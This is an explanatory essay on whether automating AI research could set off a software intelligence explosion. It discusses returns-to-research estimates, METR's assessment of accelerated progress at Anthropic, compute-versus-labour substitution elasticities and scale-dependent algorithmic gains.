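
In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI systems already do all AI research and ask whether progress would then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Their answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

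This r is the return to research from the calculation above, and it equals λ/β, the reproduction number of the Jones-type model. When AI does all the research and effort rises in step with efficiency, the other two factors multiply to 1, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. At present they multiply to about 0.56, even if one accepts the fourfold speed-up. The loop could therefore be too weak today but strong enough after full automation.

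Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates of r:

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | language models |
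| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | computer vision |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. All the estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research and had more computers to work with every year. Applying them to a fixed stock of chips assumes that the progress would have been possible without the extra computers.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned such estimates into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If AI fully automates AI research, they think there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress will fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years will. They based these judgements on a simple model, and their range for r runs from strongly fading progress to very fast acceleration. Fitting more than three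 years of progress into one doesn't require r to be above 1. If automation suddenly multiplied the research effort, several years of progress could come quickly even if each further doubling took longer than the last.

### An explosion in 49 per cent of simulations

Tadepalli objects to measuring all research effort on one scale. If enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

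AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to grow fast enough, because the slower of the two determines the pace of progress in the long run. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit progress. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, which leaves less AI labour for each task.

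Tadepalli divides the annual growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 in natural logarithms (a factor of about 2.5), by that of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 (a factor of about 2.4). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for about 46 per cent of that growth. The spread of task lengths in METR's collection suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. These figures give a return of 3.45, well above 1.

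Since every input is uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of the runs, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37 per cent only capability improved fast enough, and in 7 per cent only efficiency did. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, but other reasonable ranges would give different results, so the paper warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion.

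The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, while knowing everything else would remove 24 per cent. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

That rate is an average of four estimates that differ widely. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of 1.17 a year, which other researchers inferred from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test. That estimate alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36. The lowest estimate, 0.09, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, and would give a return of about 0.1. The average is so close to 1 partly because of the weights Tadepalli happened to choose.

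The model has other gaps, most of which Tadepalli points out. It leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be a serious bottleneck. It treats AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency, and this makes an explosion look less likely. The evidence on task lengths is also thin, because the longest task in the sample took people 18.5 hours, while real research projects take months.

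Tadepalli's condition concerns what happens eventually, as AI improves without limit, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the loop is too weak now. In this model, sustained acceleration also means growth to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth to infinity is harder than such models suggest, because the time each cycle of the loop takes must shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

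### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

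The main public evidence for this is a series of scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that only Anthropic can use.

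METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted so long.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

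The doubling therefore deserves more confidence than the 80 per cent. Even so, METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, redraws the graph as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. That version also fits the scores well and would mean a smaller lasting acceleration.

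Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models probably explain little of METR's result, since the first ones appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period. But they show how much one new method can speed up progress, and it is hard to rule out that another method, whose details are secret, contributed to METR's result.

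METR found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its view of the likely bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### A doubled pace is not a self-sustaining one

AI could double the pace of progress while the self-improvement loop is still well below the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Suppose new chips and staff would produce one point of progress by themselves, and each point leads through better AI to another half point. That half point leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on, for a total of two points. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but the loop is only half as strong as it would have to be to reach the threshold.

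A loop of strength x, where 1 is the threshold, multiplies the pace of progress by 1 ÷ (1 − x). If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, it has multiplied the pace by 1.8, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.44. Even a threefold speed-up due entirely to AI, the top of METR's range, would require a strength of only 0.67. This conversion is rough because it assumes that the loop's strength is constant and that progress has settled at its new pace. Neither is likely for a change that began only a year earlier, and a loop that is still getting stronger could pass the threshold later.

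Davidson, who had argued in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion was plausible, drew a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson treats the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The link from better models to more research labour now looks much stronger to Davidson, while the link from more labour to more total research looks only a little stronger. A doubled pace rules out the view that compute for experiments was already a tight limit, but compute could still become one later.

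The distinction is easy to miss because Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. A company could cross either threshold even if its self-improvement loop would fade without new chips.

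### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale used above, that is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to what Cunningham and colleagues calculated when labour makes up only a third of research effort. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence.

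A loop that weak would speed up steady progress by only 11 to 25 per cent, which is below METR's range. So Naam and METR do disagree about the present, unless much of the acceleration at Anthropic has causes other than AI. Noahpinion, the economics blog that published Naam's article, says one of his arguments was that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's data have weakened that argument considerably, at least for Anthropic.

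Naam's other evidence concerns how much AI can do alone. In data OpenAI published on internal research tasks, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, with no clear improvement by July. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about three hours. Using a rule of thumb that links ECI scores to task length, Naam would have expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that rate at about four hours, 16 times his estimate from the company's own data. He also notes that Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the company's research tasks but completed none autonomously.

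Another test in 2026 had a similar result. Agents tried to reproduce the research in papers that had not yet been published, and the original researchers rejected the agents' results.

Naam grants that benchmarks and OpenAI's internal tasks are not directly comparable. Benchmark tasks have a clear goal and an automatic score, while a real research task may depend on what only colleagues know. But the gap is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of research ability.

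AI's need for frequent help is much weaker evidence about the strength of the loop today, because an assistant that needs help every quarter of an hour can still double a researcher's output. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI currently speeds up their work mainly by helping people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Autonomy matters most for the forecasts by Eth, Davidson and Houlden, which start only when AI no longer needs human help.

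Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as capability. Benchmark indices measure performance on problems with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, while Naam's data measure unaided work on problems as they come up in research. The indices are a fair guide to future progress if the important parts of AI research have checkable answers, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in a passage that Noahpinion quotes. But if those parts depend mostly on judgement, the indices will overstate the loop's strength.

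### How far to trust self-reported speed-ups

The fourfold productivity gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation was based on people's own estimates of how much AI helped them, and later estimates were higher. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

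The second reason could explain most of the gap between a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company. If labour makes up a third of research effort, making labour 12 times as productive raises total effort by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. So the polls could be roughly right and still be weak evidence about the strength of the loop.

But there are good reasons to think people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They were slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge their own speed. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it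 gave the company's staff survey little weight, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's (2026) wider survey of technical workers, the median answer was that AI made respondents three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value when the extra tasks people finish are less important, such as writing software they would otherwise not have bothered with.

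Exaggeration distorts comparisons over time less. If employees always claim twice the true gain, a rise from sixfold to twelvefold still reflects a real doubling. By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, that doubling would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if the newer model were less than about 4.5 ECI points better (ln 2 × 6.5) and research effort had risen as much as individual productivity. Exaggeration would still distort their own estimate, because it compares a self-reported gain in 2026 with an assumed gain of zero in early 2025. If the true gain was twofold instead of fourfold, that estimate falls from 9 per cent per ECI point to 4 per cent.

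Counting output avoids relying on people's opinions, but it requires assumptions about the quality of that output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies researchers' effective output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before AI wrote much of it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

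### What the companies could measure

AI companies have data that would settle much of this, such as the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show how to use that share to estimate the gain in research effort per ECI point. Older studies suggest that making a model one point better is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of it. Multiplying this percentage by the share gives the gain in total research effort. Even at 30 per cent, the share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold of 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for the share, though OpenAI's hundredfold increase in coding inference suggests that it is rising quickly.

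Outsiders also know little about how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024, so they cannot tell how much of a new model's improvement came from better algorithms rather than more compute. That means they cannot measure the efficiency progress on which both Tadepalli's result and Cunningham and colleagues' threshold depend. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. But as Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals, which are not enough to test a model of automation.

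Companies have commercial reasons for keeping such figures secret. McCandlish's argument about giving rivals a roadmap applies to some of these figures, but much less to others. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, or twice as much of both. The answers would show how far research depends on compute without revealing how anyone trains a model.

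## Whether better software can make up for a fixed stock of chips

If a company could keep improving its AI using only better algorithms and the chips it already owns, the objection from cost would be much weaker against the first four steps of the argument. The company would still have to pay for electricity and staff, but those bills would not have to grow.

AI research needs at least someone to think of an improvement and compute to test it. The growth model described earlier has only one input, research effort, so it makes it look easy for better software to make up for a fixed stock of chips.

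### Two uses for the same chips

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they have to train models to find out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while the other 90 per cent went to experiments, broadly defined as training that did not directly shape a released model.

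Once AI systems do the research, a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers, or faster and smarter ones. But unless they also allow more useful experiments, a growing number of researchers will have to share the same number of test runs.

### How labour and compute combine

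Economists describe this kind of situation with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is research output, which takes the place of research effort in the growth model. K is compute for experiments, N is research labour (human and AI), and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. They are complements when σ is below 1, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

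Suppose both inputs have equal weight and compute stays at 1. If labour is also 1, research output is 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

F = 2 / (1 + 1/N)

Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As labour grows without limit, 1/N approaches zero and output approaches 2, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would at most double research output. With an elasticity of about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is (1/2)^(−5), or 32. If the elasticity is 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

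| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | about 250,000 | no ceiling |

Raising the elasticity from 0.83 to 1 removes the ceiling, and nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to tell those two values apart. The results in the rows are also close together at first. With ten times the labour, output rises between 1.8 and 4.3 times, so a company could greatly increase its AI labour without learning which row applied to it.

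Anthropic may be in this position now. Its employees' reported twelvefold gain in productivity and METR's estimate of a doubled pace are consistent with very different elasticities. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, 12 times the labour gives 1.85 times the output, which is close to the ceiling. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of one third on labour, it gives 2.3 times the output, as calculated earlier, and there is no ceiling. We can't tell from these figures which elasticity is right, because Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed.

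### When the acceleration would end

Progress would stop accelerating well before research output reached its ceiling. Suppose r, the return to research, is 3, which is within Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4. With equal weights on labour and compute, 1 per cent more labour at first adds half a per cent to research output, so the effective return is 1.5 and progress accelerates. But as labour outgrows compute, each extra per cent of labour adds less. With an elasticity of 0.83, the effective return falls to 1 when labour has grown 32-fold. Progress slows from then on, though research output has reached only about 4.2 times its starting level, compared with a ceiling of 32 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress starts to slow once labour has doubled.

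Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for acceleration that never ends. In the notation of the growth model, where λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, they are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, just as in the model without compute.
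- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight on labour must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on progress but still slows it a lot. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate the size of this effect from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. After some adjustments, they give compute a weight of about two thirds and labour one third, so r would have to be above 3 instead of above 1. Equivalently, their central estimates of r fall from 1.89 to 0.63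 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, against the original threshold of 1.

They also estimate r directly from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its compute spending grew by a factor of about 3.7, its staff by 2.3, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. These figures give an r of about 0.96, or 0.32 after the penalty. So even without a ceiling, a software intelligence explosion would not happen unless the returns to research are much higher than these estimates or labour has a greater weight.

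### What four companies' spending shows

One way to estimate the elasticity of substitution is to observe how firms respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, a cost-minimising firm will use about 41 per cent more compute per researcher, and compute's share of its spending will fall. If the elasticity is 2.5, the firm will use more than five times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share will rise.

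Whitfill and Wu applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their data include 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, but do not cover every company in every year. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, average wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute. They assumed that AI itself did no research in this period.

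The first version of the estimate treats compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It divides research compute by training compute to get the number of such experiments, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

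The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when inputs are substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of near-frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments despite the rising price, which suggests they could not easily do without them.

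Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they accept that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version fits the data so closely. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments gives a very different ratio, though it defines experiments more broadly.

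The first version also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1, and with equal weights it would cap research output at about 325. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave an elasticity of 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1.

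Whitfill and Wu observe that accounting for training compute changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This would favour the second version, but the test is weak because the figures for research compute are simply a third of those for training compute. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

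Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, the debate relied on evidence from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that a bottleneck this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He calculated that the manufacturing figure implies a ceiling of about six times the current pace of progress, and that the economic estimates he had heard of imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times the current pace.

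Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Studies of ordinary industries typically cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times.

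Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines may gain little in the first year but find better ways to use the extra workers later. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but most of them don't show that the true elasticity is higher. Davidson argues more directly that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. Researchers could test ideas on smaller models, design better tests and stop unpromising runs early. More efficient algorithms would also let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. If efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research output doubles, whatever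 the elasticity of substitution.

This argument fails if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs. An experiment that uses 1 per cent of a company's chips for a month still uses that much after the algorithm improves, so the company cannot run more of them. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence that researchers can manage with fewer large experiments, but weaker evidence that they could keep making progress with a fixed stock of chips, because their compute for small experiments grew every year.

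Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold on today's chips, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labour. His judgement is some evidence against a low ceiling, but he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept one.

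He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines this as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, so his definition requires at least five years of progress at that rate in under a year, and a smaller acceleration would be more likely.

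Davidson and the sceptics therefore differ mainly on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If improvements found on small models also work on large ones, AI researchers can do most of their work with little compute. The history of algorithmic progress gives some reason to doubt that these improvements carry over to large models.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

One widely cited estimate is that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where these gains came from. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes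 they tested raised it by a factor of 7.9, far short of the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give. After adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, they could explain a gain of only about 76 times.

Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they compared models of different sizes. The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 and estimated a gain of 352 times.

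A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total explained gain. That total was 3,360-fold, still well below 22,000. It also depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

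Some of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore be the growing value of a few old ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Since the design stays the same, the apparent progress comes entirely from the additional compute.

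On a fixed stock of chips, these gains would stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as progress of about 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 times at small scale. If the lower rate applied to fixed compute, and their other assumptions held, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 42 per cent, instead of 15 per cent, for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a fixed, fairly small scale. Nearly all of the progress at that fixed scale came from the switch to the Transformer.

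The dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, with a constant twofold gain. The Forethought note cites two studies that found larger gains, about 7 and 20 times, that grew with compute.

Dependence on scale also makes good algorithms harder to find. An algorithm that greatly improves a large model may do little for a small one, or even make it worse. AI researchers with plenty of time but few chips might discard an algorithm as important as the Transformer because they could never test it on a model large enough to show its benefits. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

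### Did researchers look in the wrong place?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress has helped more at large scales, and use an extreme case to show why this matters. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips.

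They also offer another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have much more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of it and had little reason to look for methods that excel on a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to improving small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research responds to what is scarce.

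The reply assumes that many such algorithms remain to be found, and there is some evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5 times a year, and all of it came after the Transformer was introduced. This suggests that, at least on this measure, small-scale progress has been faster than implied by the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts and has driven much of the progress since.

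Newer evidence from Anthropic also suggests that the frontier can advance without ever-larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could still need more and more chips to find ways to improve its final training runs, even if it keeps those runs modest in size.

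A company with a fixed stock of chips could also make its training runs larger for a while. If final runs take only a tenth of its research compute, it could make them up to ten times as large by giving up experiments. This would bring some of the gains that depend on scale, but the company could get this increase only once, and it would have to stop looking for new algorithms in the meantime.

If better algorithms depend on scale, an explosion that started later could even be more likely. The Forethought note points out that each increase in compute may make algorithms useful that were useless before. AI researchers who began with 100,000 times today's training compute might find many improvements that nobody could discover now. In that case, developers might have to buy many chips first but could then make rapid progress without buying more.

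### Waiting for training runs

Even with enough compute, research takes time. If a large model takes months to train, researchers can't use it to build its successor until training is over. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite number of copies of an outstanding researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because the copies would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

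Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so developers could keep shortening the runs. This is possible, but developers can't use the same gain twice. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

Suppose a training run takes 100 days and algorithmic efficiency doubles between one run and the next. A developer that puts every gain into better models finishes ten runs in 1,000 days. Another developer splits each gain evenly between speed and quality, so each run takes about 71% as long as the one before and uses about 1.4 times as much effective compute. This developer finishes ten runs in about 331 days, and the tenth uses about 23 times as much effective compute as the first. By then, the other developer has finished only three runs,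 and the third uses four times as much as the first. Shorter runs are the better choice in this example, but only if researchers can keep doubling efficiency as the time between runs shrinks.

If runs stay the same length, the delay limits the speed of an explosion. Four three-month runs fit into a year, and each would have to raise effective compute about 18-fold to meet Davidson's definition. However, developers can also improve an existing model by training it further or building better software tools around it, and both can be much quicker than training a new one. Training time is therefore a reason to expect an explosion to take months or years instead of days, but it does not by itself prevent one.

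### An experiment inside a laboratory

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to different researchers and measuring how much each researcher improves the software. Random assignment matters because a company normally gives the most compute to its most promising projects. Simply comparing projects would therefore overstate the chips' contribution, since the success was partly due to the people or the ideas.

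To estimate the elasticity of substitution, the experiment would have to vary labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of both, and using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. AI labour would also allow a much wider range of tests, because a company can run a hundred times as many copies of a model but can't easily give a team a hundred times as many human researchers. If labour and compute had equal weight, a hundredfold increase in labour would only double a team's output at an elasticity of 0.5, but would raise it sixfold at 0.83 and tenfold at 1. These differences are large enough to measure. Varying compute separately would show whether equal weights were right.

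A public experiment in July 2026 came close to testing part of this. Cunningham and some METR colleagues had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly, with each further 1 per cent of speed costing about $2,500 in labour. The agents' budget covered experiments as well as the cost of running the agents, so they probably didn't stall for lack of compute. More copies of today's AI may run out of good ideas before they run out of chips, but a better model might not, so the experiment would need repeating with each new generation.

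Companies could carry out these experiments far more easily than outsiders. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman argue in Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that companies should publish their data on such questions. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), which includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Such figures show how a company used its chips, but not how much progress it would have made with fewer.

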